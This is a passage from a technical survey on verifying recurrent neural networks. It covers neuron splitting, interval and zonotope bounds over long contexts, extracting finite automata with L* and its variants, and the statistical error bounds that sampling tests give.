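DeepPrism took about 10 to 20% longer. On speech, the two methods' certification rates were much closer, for example 46% against 44% on one set of spoken commands. A slower variant divides each rectangle into smaller ones and combines their planes. For a two-layer network and changes of 0.014, it certified 93% of inputs with 4 rectangles and 96% with 16, at about twice the running time. Using Prover's planes or DeepPrism's made little difference in this variant. Even the better method certified only about half the inputs after seven steps.

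### Splitting neurons at zero

If a ReLU's input interval crosses zero, a verifier can also tighten its bounds by splitting the interval at zero and analyzing each part separately. ReLU is linear on each part, so the gap between the two lines disappears for that neuron. In the two-step calculation above, splitting at x_1 = 0 raises the lower bound on h_2 from −1 to −⅔. Such splitting is a form of abstraction refinement, which makes an approximation more precise where it was too coarse.

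Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, illustrate the benefit with a two-step network and assumed numbers. Two neurons have intervals that cross zero, one at step 1 (−0.04 to 0.09) and one at step 2 (−0.02 to 0.05). With both relaxed, the correct class has a lower bound of 0.18 and the best rival has an upper bound of 0.21. The rival might win, so the verifier cannot certify the input. It then splits the neuron at step 1 and recomputes everything that follows.

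| Case | Lower bound, correct class | Upper bound, best rival | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.18 | 0.21 | no |
| Neuron positive | 0.23 | 0.19 | yes |
| Neuron negative | 0.27 | 0.17 | yes |

The correct class scores highest in both cases, which together cover every possibility, so the input is certified without splitting the other neuron. Lin and Hong prefer to split neurons at early steps because an error at step 1 affects every later step.

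Splitting k neurons can create 2^k cases, so the choice of neurons matters. Lin and Hong rank the neurons whose intervals cross zero by estimated influence on the output, keep the top five, and work through them in order of time. For tanh and sigmoid, which have no corner at zero, they choose the split point that leaves the smallest area between the bounding lines.

For each of 50 inputs, the experiments increased the radius in increments of 0.001 until ordinary bound propagation failed, then tested whether splitting could certify the input at that radius. On ReLU networks with 64 hidden units that read photographs as sequences, splitting certified 32 of the 50 inputs at 8 time steps, 26 at 12, and 12 at both 24 and 32. On sequences of 45 pen strokes, it certified only 3 of 50 for the same type of network. LSTMs with 16 hidden units showed a similar decline, from 32 of 43 failed inputs at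 two time steps to 8 of 50 at seven.

A rescue in this experiment may mean that the certified radius grew by only 0.001, so the counts measure how often splitting helps but not how much. With a fixed number of splits, the method removes a smaller share of the accumulated error as the sequence gets longer. If verification still fails after splitting, the property may or may not hold, because the method is sound but does not always reach an answer.

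### Bounds for contexts of unlimited length

Linear bound propagation needs more computation for longer inputs, and the invariant method of Jacoby and colleagues requires the user to fix a horizon in advance. A verifier can instead carry a simple shape forward, using the same amount of computation at each step. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, found that whether this loses too much precision depends on how the network updates its state.

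Boxes work best when each entry of the hidden state follows its own equation,

h_t = a_t h_(t−1) + u_t

where a_t is at least 0 and less than 1, and a_t and u_t depend on the layer's input but not on the hidden state. Mamba, a recurrent language-model design, has this form, as does minGRU, the simplified GRU of Feng and colleagues. Suppose a_t is always 0.9 and perturbations can change u_t by up to 0.01. The possible error in h then follows r_t = 0.9 r_(t−1) + 0.01, which approaches 0.1 and never exceeds it, however long the input. More generally, once the verifier has intervals for a_t and u_t, repeating the update adds no further looseness. The intervals themselves can still be very loose.

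Some other recurrent designs multiply the state by complex numbers, which rotates it. Boxes can then grow without limit even if the true state shrinks. For example, an update that rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it to 0.85 times its size makes the box grow by a factor of 1.2 per step. Disks avoid this because a rotated disk is still a disk. If the multipliers do not depend on the input, the disk's radius is at most π/2 times the radius of the smallest disk with the same centre that contains the true states.

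LSTMs and GRUs allow neither guarantee. Their gates depend on the hidden state, so the old state affects the new one through several paths, with positive and negative weights. In the real network these effects partly cancel, but interval arithmetic adds up their sizes. Xie and Alanwar construct an LSTM with two hidden units in which the effect of a perturbation fades quickly, but the interval box still ends up at least 0.94 wide for any perturbation, however small. In trained networks too, the true update shrank small differences for a typical document, while the interval version enlarged them by a factor of about 1.2 to 2.3 per word.

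The effect on certificates was severe. Xie and Alanwar trained two-layer networks with 64 units per layer to classify film reviews, and perturbed one word's vector at various distances from the end of the input. They compared boxes with zonotopes, shapes that record how errors in different entries are related. Each zonotope's budget, the number of separate error terms it keeps from one step to the next, was 2,048. The table gives the median certified radius over 200 documents.

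| Distance in words | GRU, box | GRU, zonotope | LSTM, box | LSTM, zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.022 | 0.046 | 0.030 | 0.078 |
| 16 | 0.00000014 | 0.019 | 0.0000015 | 0.051 |
| 128 | 0 | 0.0081 | 0 | 0.038 |
| 512 | 0 | 0.00012 | 0 | 0.012 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 0.000000097 | 0 | 0.0024 |

With Mamba, the box radius instead grew about ninefold between distances 1 and 1,024, because a distant word has less influence on the result. But the radius at distance 1 was only 0.00007, because the intervals for a_t and u_t were very loose.

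Zonotopes with more terms work over longer distances. With 8,192 terms, about half the GRU documents kept at least a tenth of their initial radius at distance 1,024, and with 16,384 terms about three quarters did. One bound with 16,384 terms took 48 seconds, compared with about 0.4 seconds for a box. Backward linear propagation also preserved the radius at distance 64, where boxes certified nothing, but took almost three minutes per bound. Nobody knows whether a shape of some fixed size would suffice for LSTMs and GRUs at every distance.

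For networks of the Mamba and minGRU type, Xie and Alanwar derive certificates that cover a document preceded by any number of copies of a given passage, with different perturbations allowed in each copy. With ordinary training, these certificates covered at most 0.5% of documents. When the researchers included the certificate in the training objective and limited how slowly the network could forget, a minGRU-type model reached 83.7% accuracy, and its certificates, which allowed every word to change to a synonym, covered 72.2% of documents. A further certificate covers every preceding text composed from a chosen set of words. For the same model, it covered 75.7% of documents when the set contained one word and none when it contained eight.

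The certificates apply to the network in exact arithmetic. A deployed network rounds its numbers, usually to 32 bits, and Xie and Alanwar do not claim that their results hold for the rounded network. Proofs from the weights can therefore depend on assumptions about the arithmetic as well as the input set.

### Robustness is a different property from obeying a rule

Marzari and Marchesini observe that existing RNN verification methods mainly address robustness to bounded changes over a fixed number of steps. A robustness proof covers only one input and those near it, and it does not show that the network's answer is right. For example, the toy parity network accepts "oo", which it receives as the inputs 1 and 1. If each input varies by up to 0.1, the output stays between 0.8 and 1.1, above the threshold of ½. The network is therefore provably robust around "oo", even though the property forbids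 that word.

Certifying more words does not remove the limitation, because there are infinitely many words. If the perturbation is enlarged to cover all letters at once, a verifier may report violations that no word can cause. For example, an interval from 0 to 1 contains both letters of the toy alphabet, but also ½, which is not a letter. The network accepts the single input ½ although it rejects "o".

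An invariant could in principle prove a rule for words of every length. The verifier would attach a set of hidden states to each state of the property automaton. Each set must contain every hidden state the network can have at that point, and reading a letter must take every hidden state in a set into the set attached to the automaton's next state. If the network rejects every hidden state in the sets attached to the automaton's rejecting states, it satisfies the property. This requires finding several compatible invariants at once, for a hidden state that may have hundreds of entries. Even separate bounds on 8 units were too weak in many of the speaker recognition queries.

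Work on agents comes closest to rules of this kind. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* describes an algorithm by Hosseini and Lomuscio that infers inductive invariants for safety properties that have no time limit. The paper extends verification to systems of several agents with memory and to arbitrary formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), including formulas about unlimited time. Because the general problem is undecidable, no such method can settle every case. Verifying a surrogate automaton avoids the search for invariants, but the proof covers only the surrogate.

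## Learning a finite automaton that imitates the network

A surrogate DFA fitted to the network's training data would describe the data, but the network may have generalised from them differently. Fitting one is also hard. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, point out that finding the smallest DFA consistent with a fixed set of labelled words is NP-hard in general. The problem becomes much easier if the learner can choose the words, which is possible here because a trained network can label any word. The L* ("L-star") algorithm from Angluin (1987), *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, learns a DFA by choosing words to be labelled.

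L* learns an unknown regular language by putting two kinds of query to a teacher. A membership query asks whether a given word is in the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed DFA, the hypothesis, recognises exactly that language. If it does not, the teacher returns a counterexample, which is a word that the hypothesis classifies wrongly. This word need not violate any property being verified.

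### The observation table

L* stores the answers in an observation table. Each row belongs to a word w and each column to an ending e. The entry is 1 if the language contains w followed by e, and 0 otherwise. The first column belongs to the empty word, written λ, so it shows whether the language contains w itself. The upper part of the table holds words that may stand for states of the DFA. The lower part holds every one-letter extension of those words that is not already in the upper part.

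If two words lead to the same state of a DFA, the DFA accepts both or rejects both when the same ending is added to each. Words with different rows must therefore lead to different states. L* provisionally assigns words with equal rows to the same state and revises this if a later answer contradicts it.

The table must meet two conditions before it can become a DFA:

- It is closed if every lower row equals some upper row. If one does not, some letter leads to a state that the upper part lacks. L* then moves that word to the upper part and adds its one-letter extensions to the lower part.
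- It is consistent if any two upper words with equal rows still have equal rows after the same letter is appended to both. If they do not, one state would have two different successors for that letter. L* then adds a column that separates the two words. Its ending consists of the letter followed by the old ending on which the extended words differ.

Each distinct upper row then becomes a state. The row of λ is the starting state, and the accepting states are the rows with a 1 in the column λ. From the row of w, the letter a leads to the row of wa. This row is also a state because the table is closed, and it is the same whichever word represents the state w belongs to because the table is consistent.

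For the toy network, which accepts words with an even number of o, the first table needs three membership queries.

| Part | Word | λ |
|---|---|---|
| upper | λ | 1 |
| lower | o | 0 |
| lower | c | 1 |

The table is not closed, because no upper row equals the row of "o". L* moves "o" to the upper part and queries its extensions, "oo" and "oc".

| Part | Word | λ |
|---|---|---|
| upper | λ | 1 |
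| upper | o | 0 |
| lower | c | 1 |
| lower | oo | 1 |
| lower | oc | 0 |

Every lower row now equals an upper row, so the table is closed. It is also consistent, because the two upper rows differ. The resulting DFA has an accepting state for λ and a rejecting state for o. The letter o switches between them, because the row of "oo" equals the row of λ, and c leaves the state unchanged. This is the parity automaton with states *even* and *odd*, found with five membership queries. An equivalence query would confirm it.

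### How a counterexample enlarges the table

The learner never forms a wrong hypothesis about the toy network, so a second example shows what happens after a wrong hypothesis. Suppose a network accepts exactly the words without two consecutive o's. It accepts λ, o and c, so the first table contains only 1s. The table is closed and consistent, and it gives a one-state DFA that accepts every word. The equivalence query returns a counterexample, such as "oo".

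L* adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to the upper part, which now contains λ, o and "oo". In the column λ, their entries are 1, 1 and 0. The rows of λ and o are equal, but appending o to each gives o, which the network accepts, and "oo", which it rejects. The table is therefore inconsistent, so L* adds a column for the ending o.

| Part | Word | λ | o |
|---|---|---|---|
| upper | λ | 1 | 1 |
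| upper | o | 1 | 0 |
| upper | oo | 0 | 0 |
| lower | c | 1 | 1 |
| lower | oc | 1 | 1 |
| lower | ooo | 0 | 0 |
| lower | ooc | 0 | 0 |

The three distinct upper rows are the states *clear*, *warned* and *broken* of the property automaton from the first section. L* recovered this automaton with 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

Every counterexample leads to at least one new distinct row. If the smallest DFA for the language has n states, there can be at most n distinct rows, because different rows require different states. L* therefore finds that DFA after at most n equivalence queries. The total running time is polynomial in n, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample.

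### A network as the teacher

Membership queries to an RNN are exact and take little computation, but exact equivalence queries are impractical, and for some classes of network undecidable. Anyone who applies L* to an RNN must therefore replace the equivalence query with an approximate test.

L* may also never stop, because the network's language need not be regular. For example, a network might accept exactly the words with balanced brackets. The ending ")))" completes a balanced word after three opening brackets, but not after four. Each depth of nesting therefore needs its own row, and the table can grow without limit. Fixed-precision arithmetic keeps the table finite in principle, but it may still be far too large to build.

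Even a network trained on a simple regular language can cause this problem. If it misclassifies a few scattered words, an exact DFA must reproduce all of these errors, and L* cannot ignore them as noise.

### Bounded-L*

*Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (Mayr and Yovine, 2018) deals with both problems with a variant called Bounded-L*. It builds the observation table as before, but replaces the equivalence query with a random sample of words. The algorithm stops if the network and the hypothesis agree on the whole sample; otherwise, a word on which they disagree becomes the counterexample. The sample grows slightly each round, which keeps the total chance of wrongly accepting a hypothesis below δ. The user also sets a maximum number of states and a maximum length for membership queries, and the algorithm stops when it reaches either limit.

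A run can therefore end in two ways. If the last hypothesis passed its test, it has a PAC guarantee, with ε as the upper bound on the probability that the network and the DFA disagree on a random word. If the run reached a limit, the algorithm returns a DFA that failed its last test. The number of disagreements in the sample still gives a bound on the error, but a weaker one than the user requested.

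Mayr (2019), in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks as a Method for Black Box Explainability*, tested the algorithm on LSTMs trained on words from known automata. One network had learned its language without error, and all 100 runs recovered the original automaton. Another had learned badly and disagreed with its target on 43% of test words. With ε and δ at 0.05 and a limit of 10 states, all 20 runs reached the limit and returned six different automata between them. These had 11 to 13 states, exceeding the limit because the algorithm counts states only after building a hypothesis. Yet they disagreed with the network on fewer than 5% of test words. A surrogate can thus closely imitate even a network that performs its task poorly, which is what verification requires.

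A failed extraction can mislead a verifier, as Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021) found in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained an LSTM to recognise valid sequences of actions in a car's cruise control, and it reached 99.91% accuracy. The property allowed braking only after acceleration, with no other braking in between. With ε and δ at 0.01, four of five extractions finished within 200 seconds, but all four exceeded the state limit. The error bound that still held for these automata averaged 7%. Model checking found that three of the four broke the property. With ε at 0.001, three extractions finished, all over the state limit, and two of the resulting automata broke the property.

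The network rejected every forbidden word that the model checker returned, so all the violations were spurious. The researchers then drew 2 million random words for each of the five faulty automata and found no forbidden word that both the network and the automaton accepted. This suggests that the faults lay in the surrogates, though it does not prove that the network obeys the property.

Raising the state limit may not help, because a sufficiently accurate DFA may need an impractical number of states. Such a DFA exists for any fixed distribution over words, because some finite set of words has total probability at least 1 − ε and a DFA can store the network's answer to each word in the set.

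An extracted DFA can also pass the test when the network's language is not regular. Mayr and colleagues trained another LSTM on balanced brackets, and it classified all 50,000 validation words correctly. Every DFA extracted from it passed its test, even at an ε of 0.00005 with almost 300,000 sampled words. No DFA recognises balanced brackets at every depth, so if the network had learned the language in full, each of these DFAs is wrong on infinitely many words. The test is unlikely to catch these errors if its sample rarely contains deeply nested words.

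### Grouping the hidden states

A verifier with access to the network's hidden states can use them to extract a DFA, an approach that dates from the 1990s. The verifier divides the space of hidden states into regions and treats each region as one state of the DFA. To find the transitions, it starts from the network's initial hidden state, feeds in each letter and records the region that contains the resulting hidden state. It continues only from the first hidden state found in each region, so that one hidden state determines all of the region's transitions.

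van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, give a reason why this can work. They trained an RNN with 100 ReLU units on every sequence of up to ten bits to report whether the number of ones was odd. At each stage of training they extracted an automaton by treating identical hidden states as one state. At first the automaton grew into a tree with separate branches for different training sequences. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge until only a finite automaton remained, and the network then gave correct answers on sequences of up to 10,000 bits. The pairs that merged always agreed on the target outputs for every continuation, which resembles the criterion by which L* compares rows.

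Hidden states seldom coincide this neatly, so practical methods need a rule for drawing the regions. In 1996 Omlin and Giles divided the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals. With d units this gives q^d regions, or about 10^15 for 50 units even when q = 2. Clustering gives far fewer regions by collecting hidden states from a sample of words and sorting them into k groups of nearby points with an algorithm such as k-means.

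Hidden states that are close together may behave differently. The toy network has the hidden states (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). Its language needs only two states, but k-means with k = 2 groups (0, 0) with (1, 0) because they are closest. The network accepts in (0, 0) and rejects in (1, 0), so the resulting automaton is wrong. With k = 3 the clusters are correct, and standard minimisation then merges the two accepting states. Users typically try several values of k and keep the automaton that agrees best with the network on test words.

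### Refining the regions only where necessary

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) combines L* with such a partition. L* produces one automaton, the hypothesis, and the partition defines a second, the abstraction. If both describe the network correctly, they must agree. The method explores them in parallel, letter by letter, and checks for two kinds of conflict.

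A classification conflict occurs when the exploration reaches a word that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects, or the reverse. That word is a counterexample for L*.

A partitioning conflict occurs when two words, w₁ and w₂, lead to the same region but to different states of the hypothesis. L* always proposes a DFA without redundant states, so for some ending s the hypothesis accepts one of the words w₁s and w₂s and rejects the other. The abstraction classifies both words the same way, so at least one of the two automata is wrong. The method runs the network on w₁s and w₂s to find out which. If the hypothesis misclassifies either word, that word goes to L* as a counterexample. Otherwise the region is too coarse, and the method splits it to separate the hidden states that w₁ and w₂ reach.

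The toy network shows the second case. Suppose L* has proposed the parity automaton and the partition starts as a single region.

1. The words λ and o lead to the same region but to the states *even* and *odd*. The network accepts λ and rejects o, as the hypothesis predicts, so the region is at fault. A split at u = ½ separates (0, 0) from (1, 0).
2. The word "oo" leads to (2, 1), which lies in the same region as (1, 0), although the hypothesis is now in *even* and not in *odd*. The network again agrees with the hypothesis, so the method separates these two hidden states as well.
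3. With three regions, the exploration finds no further conflict. Two regions correspond to *even* and one to *odd*, which is allowed, and the method accepts the hypothesis.

For each split, the method trains a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points with a wide-margin boundary, and stores the boundary in a decision tree. Each split adds only one region, however many units the network has.

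Such a coarse start can make the method stop too soon, so its first split is more aggressive and cuts the space along up to ten hidden units whose values differ most between the conflicting states. The method also checks a few extra words before it accepts a hypothesis. In Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022), *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*, removing these measures lowered agreement between the automaton and the network from 100% to about 55% for LSTMs with 500 units trained on ten-state languages.

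Weiss and colleagues also compared the method with the older approaches on 180 LSTMs and GRUs trained on 30 randomly generated regular languages. The figures below are averages for networks with 100 units per layer, trained on ten-state automata over three letters. The last column gives agreement with the network on words of 100 letters.

| Network | Method | Time (seconds) | States | Agreement |
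|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | L* with refinement | 21 | 23 | 99% |
| LSTM | k-means | 63 | 12 | 75% |
| LSTM | two intervals per unit | 501 | 83,402 | 100% of the 32% covered |
| GRU | L* with refinement | 14 | 23 | 100% |
| GRU | k-means | 27 | 11 | 94% |
| GRU | two intervals per unit | 500 | 103,488 | 100% of the 34% covered |

The method with two intervals per unit ran out of time, so its automata lacked many transitions and could not process most long words. Clustering did much better on GRUs than on LSTMs, and Weiss and colleagues do not explain why.

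They also tested whether the partition finds counterexamples that random sampling misses. It made little difference on seven small benchmark languages. L* with random sampling recovered all seven in about 10 seconds each, while the partition needed less than a second. Balanced brackets mixed with the letters a to z were much harder for random sampling, because random words rarely contain nested brackets that balance. With 400 seconds per network, random sampling produced automata that handled nesting to depth 2 for a GRU and depth 3 for an LSTM, while the partition reached depth 8 for both. For the GRU, the partition found the counterexample "(())" in 1.2 seconds, whereas random sampling took 33 seconds to find the equivalent "(()i)ma".

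### Errors in networks with perfect test scores

Each counterexample is a word that the network and a simple hypothesis classify differently, and sometimes the network is wrong about the intended language. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training words and 2,000 test words correctly. Extraction produced seven new counterexamples, three of which the network had misclassified. It accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", although none of them contains an @. The search for "25.net" took 1.6 seconds. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds, and clustering returned an automaton that rejects every word.

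Another LSTM was trained on a language in which the digits 1 to 5 must appear in order, with letters scattered among them. It too had perfect training and test scores. After 9.5 seconds L* proposed the intended automaton, but the method did not accept it and kept exploring. After another 85 seconds it found "aca11", which the network accepts although it lacks the digits 2 to 5. A verifier who had stopped at the earlier automaton would have had an incorrect model of the network, even though that automaton matched the intended language.

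A GRU trained on simple bracketed lists accepted "[S,", which never closes its bracket. A GRU trained on balanced brackets accepted an unbalanced word even though it had classified more than 44,000 training words correctly. These words are violations if the property is the intended language, but recognising them as violations requires knowing that language, because extraction shows only where the network and the hypothesis differ.

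Networks with such errors are also the hardest to extract automata from. For the email network, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states after 178 seconds, but its outputs on the training words were barely better than random. For the bracketed lists, extraction reached 441 states in 400 seconds without finishing, although this automaton agreed with the network on all sampled words. A large automaton means that the network's language is at least as complicated, because L* separates two states only if the network's outputs require it.

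More time helps little in such cases. In the extended version of their paper, Weiss and colleagues let extractions from imperfectly trained networks run for up to 1,000 seconds, and accuracy was only slightly higher than with 50 seconds. Most of the time went into enlarging the observation table. In every 1,000-second run, a single update to the table took more than 314 seconds, while the average equivalence test took less than 1.5 seconds. Adriaensen and Maene saw the same pattern when they adapted the method to transformers. It often recovered the target automaton exactly, but returned a large one at the time limit if the transformer had failed to generalise to longer sequences.

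### What each route needs and guarantees

| Route | Needs | Test of the automaton | Guarantee if the run finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | hidden states for a sample of words | agreement on test words | none beyond the test result |
| Bounded-L* | yes/no answers and a distribution of words | random sample | error at most ε with confidence at least 1 − δ, for that distribution |
| L* with refinement | yes/no answers and hidden states | comparison with the abstraction | no bound on the error |

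The refinement method offers no bound because it follows only one hidden state from each region. Another hidden state in the same region may behave differently when the network reads some ending, and the exploration might never reach it. Weiss and colleagues state that agreement between the hypothesis and the abstraction does not guarantee agreement with the network. Bounded-L* has a better guarantee but searches less effectively, since it can miss any error that random words rarely trigger.

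A verifier who can read the hidden states could combine the partition with random sampling. The verifier would use the partition to search for counterexamples and, after finding none, test a random sample to bound the remaining error. In some experiments, Weiss and colleagues already check 100 random words before they accept a hypothesis. Treated as a single test, a sample of that size supports an error bound of about 3% at 95% confidence, and only for words of up to ten letters.

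## How sampling puts an error probability on a verdict

The error bound of about 3% for 100 agreeing words comes from a calculation that uses only yes/no answers, so it applies to every architecture.

### The chance that a bad surrogate passes

Let p be the unknown probability that the network and the surrogate disagree on a word drawn from some fixed distribution. The test draws m words independently and passes the surrogate only if the two agree on all of them. They agree on one word with probability 1 − p, so they agree on all m with probability (1 − p)^m. If p is greater than the tolerated error ε, this probability is less than

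(1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm)

The inequality holds because 1 − ε is never greater than e^(−ε). To limit the chance that such a surrogate passes to δ, we set e^(−εm) equal to δ and solve for m:

m = (1/ε) ln(1/δ)

With ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 100 words. This number does not depend on the size of the network or the number of states in the surrogate. Higher confidence (a smaller δ) requires far fewer extra words than higher accuracy (a smaller ε). With ε = δ = 0.005, the test needs 1,060 words. Lowering δ to one in a million raises this to 2,764, while lowering ε to one in a million instead would raise it to about 5.3 million.

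### Several tests in one run

A learner such as Bounded-L* tests a new hypothesis in every round, and a bad hypothesis can pass any of these tests by luck. If each test had a 0.005 probability of wrongly passing a bad hypothesis, a run through 100 bad hypotheses would have a 39% chance of accepting one.

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, avoids this by making the tests stricter as the run continues. The i-th test may wrongly pass a bad hypothesis with probability at most δ/2^i, which requires

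m_i = (1/ε)(i ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

words. The failure chances δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on add up to at most δ, however many rounds the run takes. Mayr and colleagues use this formula for Bounded-L*, and *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) uses it for another automata learner.

For the third test with ε = δ = 0.005, i ln 2 is 2.079 and ln(1/δ) is 5.298. Dividing their sum, 7.378, by 0.005 and rounding up gives 1,476 words. Each further round adds about 139 words, so the hundredth test needs 14,923.

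The argument holds only if every test uses a fresh sample. The learner has already used earlier counterexamples to correct its hypothesis, so agreement on those words would be weak evidence of agreement on other words.

A confidence of 1 − δ means that a surrogate with error above ε passes the test with probability at most δ. It does not give the probability that a surrogate that passed is good, meaning that its error is at most ε. Suppose a poor learner produces 1,000 surrogates, all with errors above ε, and we test each one once with δ = 0.005. On average at most five will pass, but all of those will be bad. The share of good surrogates among those that pass also depends on how often the learner produces good ones, which the test does not measure.

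### Hoeffding's inequality and when to use it

Khmelnitsky and colleagues derive the sample size for their basic random test from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed share p̂ is likely to be from the true probability p:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²)

Setting the right-hand side to δ gives

m = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Their algorithm uses this formula, although the accompanying proof swaps the two parameters. With ε = δ = 0.0005, the values in their main comparison, the formula requires about 16.6 million words, while Angluin's requires about 16,600 for the first test. The ratio is 1/(2ε), so it grows as the tolerated error shrinks.

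Hoeffding's inequality requires so many words because it holds for every value of p. When p is near ½, the observed share fluctuates by about 0.5/√m, so estimating p to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² words. Fewer words are enough when the sample contains no disagreements, because such a sample would be very unlikely if p were above ε. The number needed is then about 1/ε times a logarithmic factor.

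The basic test of Khmelnitsky and colleagues stops at the first violation, so it reports "satisfied" only if it finds none. The shorter formula covers exactly this case. The longer one is still valid, but it requires 16.6 million words, and that many without a violation would support an error bound of about 0.0000005, a thousand times stronger than the one requested. Khmelnitsky and colleagues use the shorter formula for their surrogate-based algorithms.

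Hoeffding's inequality is useful when a surrogate may pass with some disagreements. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) applies it to automata that can store input values, which a randomised search fits to the network. Because this search may never reach perfect agreement, the user chooses a target agreement rate q and a margin ε, and the test draws ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) words. The logarithm contains 1/δ instead of the two-sided bound's 2/δ because only overestimates of the agreement rate matter. If the surrogate disagrees with the network on at most a fraction 1 − q of the sampled words, it passes, and its true agreement rate is at least q − ε with confidence 1 − δ. For example, with q = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the test draws 14,979 words and allows up to 149 disagreements, and a surrogate that passes agrees with the network on at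 least 98% of words, with 95% confidence.

Other methods can estimate p itself with fewer samples than Hoeffding's bound. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) compared how many samples different methods need to estimate a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's bound requires 18,445. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial probabilities of yes/no outcomes, requires 9,701 in the worst case, and a corrected version of the Wilson interval requires 9,700. Budde and colleagues advise against using Hoeffding's bound to estimate probabilities.

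Sampling needs even fewer runs if all outcomes are the same. *Confidence Intervals*, part of the documentation for the model checker UPPAAL, gives an example with ε = δ = 0.05, for which Hoeffding's bound requires 738 runs. By the "rule of three", m identical outcomes limit the probability of the other outcome to about 3/m with 95% confidence, so 30 successes in a row are enough to put the success probability between 0.9 and 1. The rule is the all-agree formula with δ = 0.05, since ln 20 ≈ 3.

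The textbook interval for a proportion, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/m), is unsafe here because it has zero width when p̂ is 0. If the surrogate agreed with the network on all ten sampled words, the interval would seem to prove that the surrogate never errs. Budde and colleagues classify this interval as unsound, along with several others based on the normal approximation, and found that many statistical model checkers use unsound methods. Checking the interval after every sample and stopping once it is narrow enough is also unsound, even with Clopper–Pearson intervals, because the sample's average and the interval's width are correlated.

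### When the last test fails

Bounded-L* may reach its state limit and return a surrogate that has just failed its test. Mayr and colleagues derive an error bound for this case from the number of disagreements, k. If the true error is p, the probability of exactly k disagreements among m words is

C(m, k) p^k (1 − p)^(m−k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of m. Replacing p^k by 1 and 1 − p by e^(−p) can only make this expression larger, so the probability is at most C(m, k) e^(−p(m−k)). Setting that equal to e^(−εm), the failure chance of the original test, and solving for p gives a new error bound:

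ε_k = (εm + ln C(m, k)) / (m − k)

With no disagreements, ε_k equals ε. The first test with ε = δ = 0.005 has 1,199 words. If one of them is a disagreement, εm is 5.995 and ln C(m, 1) is ln 1,199, or 7.089. Dividing their sum by 1,198 gives an ε_k of 0.0109, so a single disagreement more than doubles the error bound. Because the run might have ended in any round, the theorem uses the largest ε_k over all rounds, which comes from the first and smallest sample.

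The bound is valid but pessimistic because it replaces p^k with 1, which is usually far larger. The last column of the table gives the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound for the same sample and confidence.

| Disagreements in 1,199 words | Observed rate | Bound of Mayr and colleagues | Exact binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
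| 10 | 0.008 | 0.052 | 0.019 |

This formula gave the average error bound of 7% for the cruise control surrogates. When Mayr and colleagues lowered ε from 0.01 to 0.001, the average bound rose to 23%.

### What a "satisfied" verdict bounds

Suppose the surrogate has passed its random test and model checking shows that it satisfies the property. The surrogate then rejects every forbidden word, so it disagrees with the network on any forbidden word the network accepts. The total probability of these violations is therefore at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ.

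Testing the network directly against the property gives the same bound. If m random words include no violation, the argument at the start of this section applies with "violation" in place of "disagreement". The surrogate therefore does not strengthen the guarantee, but it can lead the search to violations that random words would miss, and it can show what those violations have in common.

The bound also limits violations as a share of all words drawn, including those the network rejects. Suppose the network accepts only 1% of random words, as a network that recognises a strict format might. An ε of 0.005 then allows half of the accepted words to be violations. To ensure at most 0.5% of accepted words are violations, we would need an ε of 0.00005 and a sample 100 times as large.

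### What a "violated" verdict bounds

Mayr and colleagues prove that, with confidence 1 − δ, the total probability of all spurious violations is at most ε. This does not limit the chance that a given violation is spurious. They describe the result more broadly, saying roughly that if the surrogate breaks the property, one can conclude that the network does too, with a probability of error of at most ε.

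That chance can be close to 1 when violations are rare. Suppose ε is 0.005 and the surrogate accepts forbidden words with a total probability of 0.002. The network accepts some of the same words, with a total probability of 0.00001. The spurious violations then have a total probability of 0.00199, well within the bound. But if we draw one of the surrogate's violations at random, it is spurious with probability

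0.00199 / 0.002 = 99.5%

If the surrogate's violations have total probability v, at most a fraction ε/v of them, weighted by probability, are spurious. For v = 0.1 and ε = 0.005, that is at most 5%. If v is no larger than ε, all of them may be spurious. This was a problem in the cruise control experiment, where every violation that the model checker returned was spurious.

A reported word can be spurious even when the spurious share is low. The share describes words drawn at random, but a model checker may, for example, always return the shortest violation. Running the network on the reported word shows whether it is spurious. If it is, we can draw more words that the surrogate accepts and the property forbids, and run the network on those.

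### Dependence on the sampling distribution

All these bounds apply to the distribution from which the test draws its words. If the test stops with probability s before each letter, as in the default method of Khmelnitsky and colleagues, the average word length is 1/s − 1, or nine letters when s = 0.1. Words of any length are possible, but long ones are rare. With s = 0.1, a sample of 1,476 words has about a 4% chance of containing a word of 100 letters or more.

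Suppose a network obeys "never two o in a row" except that it accepts every word that begins with ten o's. A random word begins this way with probability 0.45^10, or about 0.00034. A test with 1,476 words finds such a word with probability

1 − (1 − 0.00034)^1,476 ≈ 0.40

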